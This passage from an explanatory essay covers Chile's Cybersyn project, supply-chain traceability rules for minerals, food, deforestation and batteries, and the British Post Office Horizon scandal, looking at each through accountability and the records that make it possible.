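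The other two parts were for planning and decisions. Checo simulated the Chilean economy so that the government could try out policies. By September 1972 it included models of inflation, national income and foreign exchange, but its builders were still learning the technique and didn't want anyone to rely on the results. The operations room had seven chairs facing one another, with screens on the walls and large buttons in the chair arms to call up charts. Beer chose buttons over keyboards so that people who couldn't type could use the room, which he meant as a prototype for workers' committees across the country. He says the room was in experimental working order in January 1973, but Medina judges that it could do very little and never became operational.

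### Three indices and a time limit

A cement works and a textile mill can't compare their output directly, so Beer converted it into ratios. They need three numbers for each activity. The actual figure is what the plant produces now. Its capability is what it could produce now with the resources it has, if it used them well. Its potential is what it could produce if it also developed those resources and removed the obstacles in its way. Productivity is actual output divided by capability, and latency is capability divided by potential. Multiplying the two gives performance, which is the same as actual output divided by potential. These are the results for two imaginary plants, in tonnes a day:

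| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 60 | 60 |
| Capability | 80 | 60 |
| Potential | 100 | 100 |
| Productivity | 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 | 60 ÷ 60 = 1.00 |
| Latency | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 |
| Performance | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 |

Both plants perform equally well overall, but the first could produce more immediately by running better, while the second is already producing all it can and needs investment to produce more. The indices are therefore more informative than output alone, but they depend heavily on two estimates. If the first plant's managers persuaded the visiting engineers that its capability was only 60, it would look the same as the second, and nobody in Santiago would ask why it was falling short. An estimate that was too high would make a well-run plant look underused.

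Beer wanted the engineers to agree these estimates with whoever ran the plant, usually a workers' committee by then. He also planned to let each factory add its own indices without revealing what they measured. The computer in Santiago would have tracked these indices and warned the factory of any change, but officials would not have known what they meant. This opacity would have protected the people being supervised, whereas opacity usually favours whoever controls a system.

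Suppose output at the first plant drops to 48 tonnes. Productivity falls to 0.60, and the software classifies this as more than a daily fluctuation. Under Beer's rule, it warns only the plant, which then has a set time to recover, say five days. An alarm goes to the next level, the enterprise that owns the plant, only if the plant doesn't recover in time. A new time limit then begins. From there the alarm can rise to the committee for that industry, then to the branch of the economy that includes it, and finally to the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if an alarm ever reached the minister, because every level below would have failed.

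Beer gave three reasons for thinking that this protected local autonomy. Senior managers would routinely receive only combined indices for their own level, so they couldn't pore over a plant's daily figures. The alarm was automatic, so it would work even if a plant's managers were too proud, lazy or corrupt to ask for help. And the people in the plant would have a say in how long they had to solve a problem themselves. Much depends on this time limit, as it would in a business that lets AI agents refer only some problems to a person. A limit of an hour would amount to constant supervision, while a limit of a year would let a shortage spread to every customer. Beer admitted that the limits could make the system oppressive, so he told the engineers to agree them with the workers' committees.

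### Meters for the public

The alarms helped officials hold plants accountable but gave citizens no way to do the same to the government. In March 1972 Beer proposed a separate scheme for this, the People's Project, also known as Cyberfolk. He argued that television had upset the balance between government and public, because ministers could now address the whole country every day while the public could still reply only through slow channels such as elections. He expected the frustration to build into unrest. He didn't think opinion polls or referendums would solve the problem, because whoever writes the questions decides what people can express a view on.

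His alternative was a simple meter with a knob that a person could set anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction. Groups of citizens would adjust their meters while watching a political broadcast. An electrical circuit would add up the settings and show the total on a large dial in the studio, visible to the politicians and everyone watching at home. Nobody would have to explain a setting or answer a particular question.

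Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, built ten of the meters in England, and the team tried them at a lecture for about fifteen people, all friends from the project. The audience soon learned to rig the system by agreeing to switch between approval and disapproval to confuse the lecturer. Beer also prepared an experiment in a factory, with a meter in each section and the total displayed in the manager's office, but the government fell before he could run it.

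Such a small trial among friends can't show whether the public would have cheated. Even if nobody cheated, a minister could see from a falling dial that people were unhappy, but not which people or why, and wouldn't have to reply. In Bovens's terms, the dial provides information without the debate, judgement or consequences that accountability also requires. Beer saw a further problem, that people might react to a policy long before they could see its effects.

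### What the government used

The telex network was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly, and it proved most valuable during the national strike that truck owners began against the government in October 1972. Shopkeepers and professional associations joined the strike. Flores set up an emergency centre where officials received about 2,000 telex messages a day, including reports of which roads were open and where trucks, fuel and materials were needed. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the government had used the network to coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers.

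The government survived, though it had to bring three military officers into the cabinet. Most of the testimony about the network's part in this comes from people who ran it or worked for the government, and nobody can know whether Allende would have fallen without it. But it is plausible that the network helped, because officials needed only fast messages from it. They read the telexes and decided for themselves where to send the trucks. Afterwards CORFO used the network to compile a daily report for the president from figures that were days old instead of six months old. When the truckers struck again in August 1973, officials could still use the network to find vehicles and roads that were open, but, as Medina observes, it couldn't stop the opposition from attacking the trucks.

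Sources disagree on how much of industry had joined the system. Beer claims that it included about 70 percent of the nationalised economy, or some 400 enterprises, by late 1972. According to Medina, Allende reported to Congress in May 1973 that 26.7 percent of nationalised firms, accounting for half of the sector's revenue, had joined at least in part. Beer may have been counting every firm with a telex connection. The official figure is safer because it is later and the government had no reason to understate its progress. The software handled even less at first. Beer says that it was routinely processing thirty indices in July 1972, enough for about three plants at his own rate of ten or a dozen per plant.

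The military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, before Cybersyn's builders had completed it. Officers tried to understand the system, gave up and dismantled its operations room. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) covers the project's full history.

### The charge of technocratic control

Critics had attacked the project months before the coup. In early 1973 one Chilean magazine called it Beer's "big brother", and another claimed that the government was controlling people by computer. The British magazines *New Scientist* and *Science for People* accused the project of excessive central control. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, doubted that the team could have built such a system in a few months and called the whole concept "beastly". That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems for them. The invitations embarrassed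 him and gave some support to the critics' suspicion that the technology would suit an authoritarian state.

Beer replied that he had never intended to centralise the economy. He said the only computer was in Santiago because Chile was poor, and that he had designed the alarms to leave each plant as much freedom as the whole system could allow. But in April 1973 he warned that if the government adopted the tools without reorganising management around them, "they could become instruments of oppression".

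The fear of mass surveillance was exaggerated. Each firm sent a handful of production figures once a day, and the software was supposed to discard most of them. The charge of central control is more serious, because the team did not follow the rule that was meant to prevent it. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results straight to CORFO, without first notifying the interventors at the plants. CORFO therefore learned of a problem before the plant had a chance to fix it. Nothing in the equipment prevented this, so the plants' autonomy depended on the operators in Santiago sending a telex to the plants before sending one to CORFO.

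Medina's evidence about factory workers weakens Beer's case more. The engineers were told to build the models with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or ignored them and dealt directly with managers. Most workers never knew that the system existed. Her source for the engineers' conduct is an interview with Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile plants. One engineer's recollection thirty years later would be weak evidence on its own, but Beer independently admits in his book that professionals on the project tended to condescend to workers and did not always consult them as he had asked. Kohn had also written to Beer in April 1973 that he hadn't met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He thought people accepted the work as long as it helped them manage in the traditional way.

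One exception was MADEMSA, an electrical appliance maker, where the interventor said that employees used the production charts to work out bonuses and found them motivating. But he also directed the national computing agency, and the factory dropped Cybersyn when he left. After the October strike, Beer pressed for workers to build the models themselves, arguing that nobody knew a plant better than the people who spent their lives in it. The team drew up training programmes, but the project ended before they could have much effect.

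The engineers' habits and Benadof's routine began before the coup, so it didn't cause them, though Beer's defenders can fairly say that two years of economic crisis were not enough to change how Chilean industry worked. Both practices also undermine the two safeguards on which Beer relied most. If engineers settled a plant's capability with its managers alone, the workers had no say in the number that officials in Santiago would use to judge them. Nor did workers have a say in the time limits if, as Medina describes, the engineers determined them.

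Raúl Espejo, who managed the project in Chile, wrote to Beer in May 1973 that ideological problems came second to building models that worked. But in *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations*, Espejo (2015) concluded from Cybersyn that transparency between citizens and policy-makers requires effective organisation as well as available information. In Chile, that would have meant telling the workers' committees about the system and giving them the power to reject a model, or to complain to someone outside CORFO when a warning went to Santiago first.

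## Tracing how minerals, food and batteries are made

Cybersyn's designers wanted Chile's ministers to have an overview of the country's factories. Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958), a short essay by an American campaigner for free markets, argues that production doesn't need such an overview. Its narrator, a pencil, claims that "not a single person" on earth knows how to make it. Loggers know how to fell cedar and miners know how to dig graphite, but neither could do the other's job, and no head office directs them. They work for pay, and prices give each of them a reason to supply what the next one needs, so shops end up with cheap pencils. Read concluded that governments should leave such people free to work this way.

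His argument works well for qualities that a buyer can check, such as whether a pencil writes or the bakery's bread is stale. But buyers can't tell from a product's price or from using it whether a mine paid an armed group, whether a farmer cleared a forest to grow the crop, or which field a contaminated lettuce came from, so they can't punish the supplier. The worse product may well be the cheaper one.

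Slow tracing also hurts suppliers. According to National Law Review's *From Farm to Fork* (2026), investigators tracing contaminated romaine lettuce in the past often needed weeks to narrow down the possible sources, because the lettuce had passed through packing houses and distributors. Meanwhile, companies unconnected to the outbreak faced suspended shipments and broad recalls because nobody could yet rule them out. The main difficulty was linking different companies' records, more than a lack of records.

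Traceability is the ability to follow a product back through every step of its production and every party involved. Each company only has to know whom it bought from and sold to, not how the whole product is made, and to keep records that an investigator can link to the next company's.

### Four ways to track a material

Certifiers use several systems to support a claim such as "certified cocoa". ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a guide from an association of sustainability standards, lists four main ones:

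| Model | What happens to the certified cocoa | What the buyer of a "certified" bar can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | It stays apart from all other cocoa | The cocoa came from one known source |
| Segregation | It mixes only with other certified cocoa | All the cocoa came from certified farms, though not which ones |
| Mass balance | It mixes with uncertified cocoa, and the company keeps accounts of the quantities | The company bought enough certified cocoa to cover the bar, which may contain none of it |
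| Book and claim | The farm sells it as ordinary cocoa and sells a certificate separately | A certified farm somewhere produced that much cocoa |

Mass balance is the method that most often misleads shoppers. Suppose a chocolate maker puts 100 tonnes of certified cocoa and 900 tonnes of uncertified cocoa in the same silo. It may then sell 100 of the 1,000 tonnes as certified. If the beans mix evenly, every tonne that leaves the silo is 10 percent certified cocoa, regardless of its label. If processing removes a fifth of the weight, 800 tonnes come out and the company may sell 80 of them as certified. The system depends on honest bookkeeping, so ISO's *Chain of custody* (2025), an international standard for mass balance, gives guidance on avoiding double counting.

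The accounts can cover a single batch, a site or a whole group of sites. With a group-wide account, one factory could sell its chocolate as certified because a sister factory in another country had bought the certified beans. ISEAL's *Chain of Custody Models and Definitions Guidance* (2025) added models, including controlled blending, in which the mixture contains a known proportion of certified material. With controlled blending, the chocolate maker could truthfully say that its bars contain 10 percent certified cocoa.

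Book and claim suits goods that suppliers can't keep separate by source. ISO's standard for the model gives electricity grids and shared gas pipelines as examples. A household that pays for renewable electricity receives the same current as its neighbours, but its payment can still go to a wind farm.

The right model depends on why the buyer wants to trace the material. Mass balance works if she wants to reward farmers for growing cocoa well, because they can earn the extra money wherever their beans end up. It doesn't work if she wants to keep something out of the product, because the uncertified material mixed in could have come from anywhere. *What is chain of custody and why is it important?*, by the tracing software company Circularise, recommends identity preservation or segregation for materials that may come from conflict zones.

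### How depth defeats tracing

Keeping materials apart is difficult when they pass through many companies. A carmaker knows who sold it a battery, but usually has to ask that supplier where the cells came from, and the cell maker has to ask its own suppliers about the metals. Each company in such a chain is a tier. Suppose that at every tier, companies can identify the supplier of 90 percent of what they buy, and that the gaps occur independently of one another. The share that someone can trace all the way back then shrinks with each tier:

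| Tiers | Share traced all the way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 53% |

The last figure is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times. To trace 90 percent of the material through six tiers, the companies at each tier would have to identify their suppliers more than 98 percent of the time. If they did so only 90 percent of the time, and a product contained ten materials with six tiers behind each, the chance of tracing all ten would be about 1 in 550.

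Gaps in tracing real supply chains aren't independent. If a few smelters process most of a metal, inspecting them covers many products at once. But gaps also cluster where someone has a reason to hide the source, so the untraced part may contain most of the material the buyer was worried about.

### Conflict minerals

The United States has tested this kind of tracing for more than a decade. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) earn money by selling or taxing minerals. Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to make companies report on four of these minerals: tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company whose products need any of the four first makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by questioning its suppliers. If the answers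 suggest that the minerals may come from the DRC or its neighbours, the company normally has to investigate their source and route ("due diligence").

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the results. Kavanagh reports in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that 1,005 companies filed in 2022, down from 1,321 in 2014. The number rose in 2023 for the first time since 2014, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals*. That year, an estimated 63 percent of companies reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from. Of those that went on to due diligence, 62 percent said they couldn't determine the source.

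Companies once seemed to be getting better at tracing their minerals. GAO found that the share that couldn't say, even provisionally, whether their minerals might come from the region fell from 67 percent in 2014 to 29 percent in 2020. The share that still couldn't say after due diligence also fell at first, from 67 percent in 2015 (GAO 2016) to 44 percent in 2020, but then rose to 53 percent in 2022 and 62 percent a year later. GAO estimates these shares from samples. Its 2020 sample of 100 filings gives a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so one year's change could be chance, but the whole rise from 44 to 62 percent is less likely to be chance.

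Knowing which country a mineral came from doesn't show whether it financed or benefited armed groups, which was the reason for asking companies about their minerals. From a sample of the filings for 2015, GAO estimated that about 97 percent of the companies that did due diligence couldn't determine this. Gold is especially difficult to trace because smugglers can easily carry it across a border and refiners can melt gold from many mines together.

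GAO also found that the rule has not reduced violence in the DRC and has probably had no effect in neighbouring countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Conflict Minerals Requirements Haven't Improved Peace in DRC, Report Says*. The rule's defenders can argue that it prevented worse fighting, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The rule was always a weak tool. As Kavanagh notes, a company that discovers it has been paying for the conflict faces no penalty under the law as long as it reports this. Companies still had to file by 1 June 2026 for the previous year, while the SEC continued to relax enforcement of some due diligence provisions, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*.

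### Two postponed rules, for food and forests

The US food traceability rule addresses the problem that slowed the romaine investigations. It covers foods such as leafy greens, fresh-cut fruit, shell eggs and some cheeses and seafood. The US Food and Drug Administration's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* says companies must record particular facts at set points between the farm and the shop.

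A farm that grows romaine keeps a map with the coordinates of each field and records the harvest. The company that first packs the lettuce gives the lot a code, which everyone who later ships or receives it has to record. If a processor chops the lettuce into a salad mix, it assigns a new code and links it to the lots that went in. In an outbreak, each company must give the FDA its records within 24 hours, normally as a spreadsheet that investigators can sort. Investigators can then follow the codes from a bag of salad back to a field without working out how each company organises its files.

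None of this is enforced yet. Consumer Reports' *FDA delays the “Food Traceability Rule” required by Congress* reports that Congress ordered the records in 2010 and that the FDA missed its 2013 deadline to propose the requirements. A campaign group sued, and a court set new deadlines, which led to the final rule in 2022. Companies had until January 2026 to comply, but the FDA proposed giving them another 30 months, and Congress then told it not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028.

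The rule may be weaker by then. The FDA exempted some cottage cheese in February 2026, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Announces New Guidance and Exemptions Under Food Traceability Rule* (2026). In October it proposed not to enforce the rule against shops and restaurants that sell up to $1 million of food a year; the existing exemption covers only those that sell up to $250,000. It also called a meeting for 6 November on changing the requirement to trace individual lots, according to National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Enforcement Discretion for Small Retailers and Restaurants* (2026). In mid-November, Marler (2026) argued in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* that whether anyone ever has to follow the rule would be decided in the next four weeks.

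The EU's deforestation regulation goes further, because it bans goods that don't meet its requirements. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. An importer of cocoa must collect the coordinates of every plot where the beans grew, as Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR* explains. It must also show that the farmers obeyed local law and that nobody cleared forest on the land after 2020. The importer files a statement in an EU database and gives customs the reference number. The chocolate maker's 900 tonnes of cocoa would be illegal to import if nobody knew where the beans grew, even if the company kept careful mass-balance accounts.

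Officials can compare the coordinates with satellite images, which is better than relying on a supplier's word. The images can show that a plot still has its trees, but not that the beans in a particular sack grew there. A trader could buy beans from newly cleared land and enter the coordinates of a legal farm.

The regulation was due to apply from December 2024. The EU postponed it twice, the second time blaming a database that couldn't yet handle the volume of information, according to The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year*. Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) says it now applies from 30 December 2026 to larger companies and from 30 June 2027 to most of the smallest. The EU also simplified the rules, and normally only the company that first puts a product on the EU market now has to file a full statement. In September 2026 the EU removed cattle hides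 from the list of products and added soluble coffee, which will be covered from December 2027, according to the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt.

Enforcement will probably be uneven at first. Ireland has proposed fines of up to €10 million or 4 percent of a company's EU turnover, and prison for some offences, but its bill was still a draft in December. The Greek news site Newsbomb reported that in November the European Commission sent warning letters to Greece, Bulgaria, Malta and Poland over gaps in how they applied the regulation. Almost three years after the deadline, Greece, Malta and Poland had not named their enforcement authorities or had not told the Commission who they were. The countries that received letters have two months to reply, and the regulation will already apply by then.

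### The battery passport

The EU's battery passport is meant to keep information attached to a battery for its whole life. From 18 February 2027, every battery for an electric car, e-bike or e-scooter, and every industrial battery above 2 kilowatt-hours, must have one before it goes on sale in the EU. People will open the record by scanning a code on the battery. SMM's *Digital Battery Passport in 2027 to support Europe’s sustainability goals* (2026) describes batteries as the first goods in a wider EU scheme of digital product passports.

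An annex to the EU's battery regulation lists the contents and, as ElevenEs' *The EU Battery Passport* notes, organises them by who can see them. In outline, the four groups are:

| Information | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, place and date of manufacture, chemistry, recycled content, expected lifetime and, once that duty applies, carbon footprint | Anyone |
| Detailed composition, part numbers and instructions for dismantling | People with a "legitimate interest", such as repairers and recyclers, and the Commission |
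| Test results that show compliance | Official testing bodies, market regulators and the Commission |
| The individual battery's condition and history of use | People with a legitimate interest |

The Commission still has to specify who has a legitimate interest. Arianee's *EU Batteries Regulation*, a timeline from a company that sells product passports, says that the Commission had not adopted the necessary act and had announced it for the last quarter of 2026. The method for calculating an electric car battery's carbon footprint is also late, which postpones the duty to declare the footprint. The passport is not automatically postponed, so it will start on time but contain less information. Arianee counts 46 compulsory items for an electric car battery.

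The company that puts the battery on the market must keep the passport accurate, and national regulators can check it. But a regulator can more easily test a battery's capacity than find out who mined its cobalt. Companies' separate duty to verify the sources of their raw materials now starts only on 18 August 2027 (Linklaters, *EU Regulation delaying due diligence rules for batteries published in the OJEU*, 2025). So for the first six months of passports, buyers will be able to scan a battery whose maker has not yet had to carry out those checks.

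### Costs, secrets and paperwork

Small producers object that these rules cost them the most. A large plantation can map its land once and spread the cost over thousands of tonnes, whereas a farmer with a few coffee bushes has to find someone to record her coordinates to sell a few sacks. The Standard reports that many coffee farmers in Kenya are struggling to meet the requirement, and that many countries have uncoordinated systems for tracking farmers' data. An importer may decide it's cheaper to stop buying from such farmers than to help them, and the farmers would then lose their market without having cleared any forest. *EUDR 2026* (2026), by the certification company SCS Global Services, claims compliance costs are down 75 percent, but importers' savings don't necessarily reach the farmers who must supply the coordinates.

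The usual way to protect small businesses is to exempt them, but this weakens the chain of records wherever an exempt business handles the product. The FDA's proposal for small restaurants could make outbreaks harder to trace, because investigators often start from the places where sick people ate. If a restaurant has no lot codes, they may have only ordinary invoices to work from. Taxpayer-funded farm mapping or simple record-keeping software would protect small producers without creating this gap.

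Companies also worry about their trade secrets. A detailed list of materials may help a rival copy a battery, and a customer with a list of suppliers can bypass the middleman. EUROBAT (2026), the European battery industry's association, wants better protection for sensitive data and a phased start for the passport, because important technical standards are incomplete. It has an interest in a lighter rule, but the concern about secrets is reasonable. The passport's separate levels of access are a good way to address it, provided that the regulators with access actually examine the data. This arrangement resembles Lazar's suggestion that the powerful can explain sensitive matters to the public's representatives in private.

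The most damaging objection is that tracing produces paperwork that moves blame down the chain and leaves conduct as it was. A manufacturer sends its suppliers a standard form, files their answers and can then say that it asked. The conflict minerals rule fits this description uncomfortably well. Much of the difference between the rules lies in what happens when a company doesn't know the answer:

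| Rule | If the company can't trace the good | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US conflict minerals | It reports this and may keep selling | In force, with some enforcement relaxed |
| US food traceability | It breaks the rule if it lacks the required records | No enforcement before 20 July 2028 |
| EU deforestation | It may not sell the good in the EU | Applies from 30 December 2026, later for most of the smallest companies |
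| EU battery passport | It may not sell a battery without a passport, but checks on raw materials start later | Applies from 18 February 2027 |

A company that is allowed to answer "we don't know" has little reason to spend money on finding out. In Bovens's terms, the conflict minerals rule provides information to a forum but attaches no formal consequence to what the information reveals. The deforestation regulation makes it expensive for companies not to know, so it is more likely to change what they buy. Its strictness also makes it more likely to push out small farmers, and helps explain why companies and governments fought so hard to delay it. There is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

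### Where a good came from, and why a machine made it that way

All four rules cover where goods come from and what they contain. As factories hand more decisions to software, an investigator may also need to know why an automated system made a good in a particular way. In a battery plant, for example, a machine-learning model might control how long electrodes spend in a drying oven. If it shortened the drying time one week, some cells could keep too much moisture, and their batteries could begin to fail two years later. The passports would help investigators find other batteries from the same plant and period in a recall, but would not show why the model shortened the drying time.

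None of the four groups of data required in the passport covers automated decisions in manufacturing. The closest is the individual battery's history, which covers its use after it left the factory. The other rules don't require records of automated decisions either. A food company must record which lots went into a salad, but not why its software chose them, and a cocoa importer must give a farm's location, but not why an automated purchasing system picked it.

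To investigate the drying oven, a regulator would need the plant's own log of the sensor readings, the model's version and the commands the model sent. Putting all this in the passport would be impractical and would expose the manufacturer's methods. The passport could instead refer to the log, which the plant would have to preserve and hand over on request, as the food rule requires companies to do with their lot records. Financial regulators already require order-level records of automated share trading, so the volume of data can be managed. The log might not explain the model's choice, but engineers could use it to rerun the model on the same readings and find out which of them changed the result.

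Records of origin would still be necessary, because investigators have to know which plant's log to open. If the fault began with a supplier whose software had changed a chemical mixture, they would also need that supplier's log, and perhaps those of its suppliers. In an economy where automated firms mostly traded with one another, gaps in the logs would compound from tier to tier, as gaps in records of materials do. If 90 percent of companies at each tier kept a usable log, investigators following a fault through six tiers would have a complete set only about half the time.

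## The British Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the Post Office, a company owned by the British government, began installing a computer system called Horizon to keep its branches' accounts. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and ran it. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office demanded it from the people who ran them. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and some went to prison.

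A single company, Fujitsu, held the main records of Horizon's errors, whereas a supply chain's records are scattered. The people accused couldn't see Fujitsu's records. Because the software was conventional, a specialist with access could often work out why a figure was wrong.

### How a shortfall appeared

Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who typically ran the post office counter inside their own shop. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash. At the end of each accounting period (a week in the early years), it calculated how much cash the branch should hold by adding the cash received to the opening amount and subtracting the cash paid out. The subpostmaster then counted the cash. If there was less than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall.

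A false record could therefore create a shortfall without any money going missing. In 2015, a member of staff at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000. The screen didn't respond as she expected, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records now showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. That error was fairly easy to spot because the shortfall was exactly three times the delivery, but other faults left no such clue.

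The standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. As written, this didn't cover software faults. But the Post Office treated a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss and assumed the branch was at fault. Subpostmasters also had to accept the figures for one accounting period before their branch could start the next. Many paid the difference from their savings. Others entered false cash figures so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them for false accounting.

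### Lee Castleton's branch

Lee Castleton took over a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, in 2003. In January 2004 Horizon began to show shortfalls that he couldn't explain. He paid the first himself, but more followed, and within about three months they came to roughly £26,000. He suspected the computer and says he rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times, but nobody found the cause. The Post Office suspended him in March and later sued him for the money.

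Castleton counterclaimed for the loss of his business. By the time the case reached the High Court, he could no longer afford lawyers, so he represented himself against the Post Office's legal team. Papers that emerged at the later public inquiry show that the Post Office was more interested in defending Horizon and warning other subpostmasters than in recovering the money.

The judge ruled against Castleton in January 2007. Castleton was the Post Office's agent and had signed the weekly accounts, so the judge held that he had to prove them wrong. A Fujitsu engineer testified that she had found no sign of a fault. Castleton could describe the shortfalls and his calls for help, but he couldn't identify an error in the software. The judge concluded that Horizon had worked properly and that Castleton or his assistants must have caused the losses. He ordered Castleton to pay the debt and the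 Post Office's costs of about £321,000, more than twelve times the debt, and Castleton went bankrupt.

To prove the accounts wrong, he would have needed the branch's full transaction data, the system's event logs, a list of faults at other branches, and an expert to interpret them. After the trial, the Fujitsu engineer noted internally that some event logs had been left out of the original disclosure. Many subpostmasters also recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble, which made a fault in a national system seem unlikely.

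### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required prosecutors in English criminal courts to prove that a computer was reliable before they could use a document it had generated. They had to show that nobody had misused the computer in a way that made it inaccurate, and that "at all material times the computer was operating properly" (quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*).

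The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, first proposed repealing section 69 in a 1995 consultation, as Christie (2023) recounts in *The Law Commission and section 69*. The Post Office argued for the repeal in its response, according to Solicitors Journal. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then applied an older presumption that, unless there is evidence to the contrary, "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2020) notes that the Commission meant this to include computers.

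Some such presumption is reasonable because it lets courts save their time for evidence that someone has reason to dispute. Till receipts, phone call records and electronic hospital notes all come from computers, and most are accurate. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, a defendant with no real doubt about the evidence could delay a trial by demanding an expert on each one. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* points out that a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents, and that prosecutors also often rely on digital evidence in rape cases.

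This presumption works for a speed camera that the police can test and a defendant's expert can examine, but it works badly when only one side can see inside the system. Prosecutors must normally prove every part of a crime, including that money is missing. If the only evidence of a loss is a figure from Horizon, presuming that Horizon is correct means presuming the loss, and the defendant has to disprove it with records that her accuser or its supplier holds. In many of the cases, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

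The Law Commission's reasoning, as Solicitors Journal describes it, relied on the mistaken beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them by entering the wrong data. Even if Horizon usually worked, that would have been weak evidence about a shortfall at a particular branch. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 branches each produce an account every week, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes 52 false shortfalls a year. If theft and human error cause another 150 large shortfalls a year that nobody can explain, the software is responsible for 52 of the 202, or about a quarter. The accounts that reach a court are selected because they show shortfalls, so software errors are much more common among them than among all accounts.

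It is harder to establish how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal blog, includes the observation that nobody is known to have quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Its absence from the transcripts doesn't show that it had no effect, because prosecutors have little reason to mention a rule that spares them from proving something. But Castleton's case was civil, so section 69 would not have applied to it, and he lost in large part because of the accounts he had signed.

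### How the subpostmasters won

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster in north Wales, led 555 claimants in a group lawsuit. Outside funding allowed them to hire the lawyers and computer experts that Castleton had lacked. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money opposing them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

In March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the contract did not make subpostmasters liable for every shortfall, and that the Post Office had to prove that a loss was real and that the subpostmaster was responsible. In December he ruled on Horizon itself. The Post Office had resisted handing over Fujitsu's known error log, in which support staff recorded faults and how to deal with them. Once the claimants obtained it, along with thousands of fault reports, both sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence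 of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser found that the version used until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's transaction data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate defendants' doubts about Horizon or disclose what it knew, and had in effect made them prove that no loss had occurred. Jo Hamilton, whose conviction was among the 39, later told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working (*Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*).

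Appeals were so slow that by early 2024 the courts had cleared only about 100 people. After a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue, Parliament passed an Act that May which quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group. Solicitors Journal puts the total at more than 700, which covers the Post Office's own prosecutions. Other prosecutors brought most of the rest of the roughly 1,000 cases. Parliament had never overturned so many court verdicts at once, and ministers accepted that the Act might clear some guilty people. The alternative was to ask elderly defendants to reconstruct twenty-year-old accounts from records that often no longer existed. The Act covers only criminal convictions, so it did not affect the judgment against Castleton.

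### Redress and the public inquiry

Lloyd reports that by 30 September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people and settled 87 percent of claims. The average payment was about £120,000, though the amounts vary widely. Many claimants accepted a fixed £75,000, and from November those who think that was too little can ask an independent assessor to review it. People with quashed convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply. Taxpayers have paid the full cost so far. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported in June that Fujitsu had still not said how much it would contribute or when.

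Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. The inquiry and a police investigation were both still running in June 2026. The Cabinet Office tracks progress on the inquiry's recommendations in *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026).

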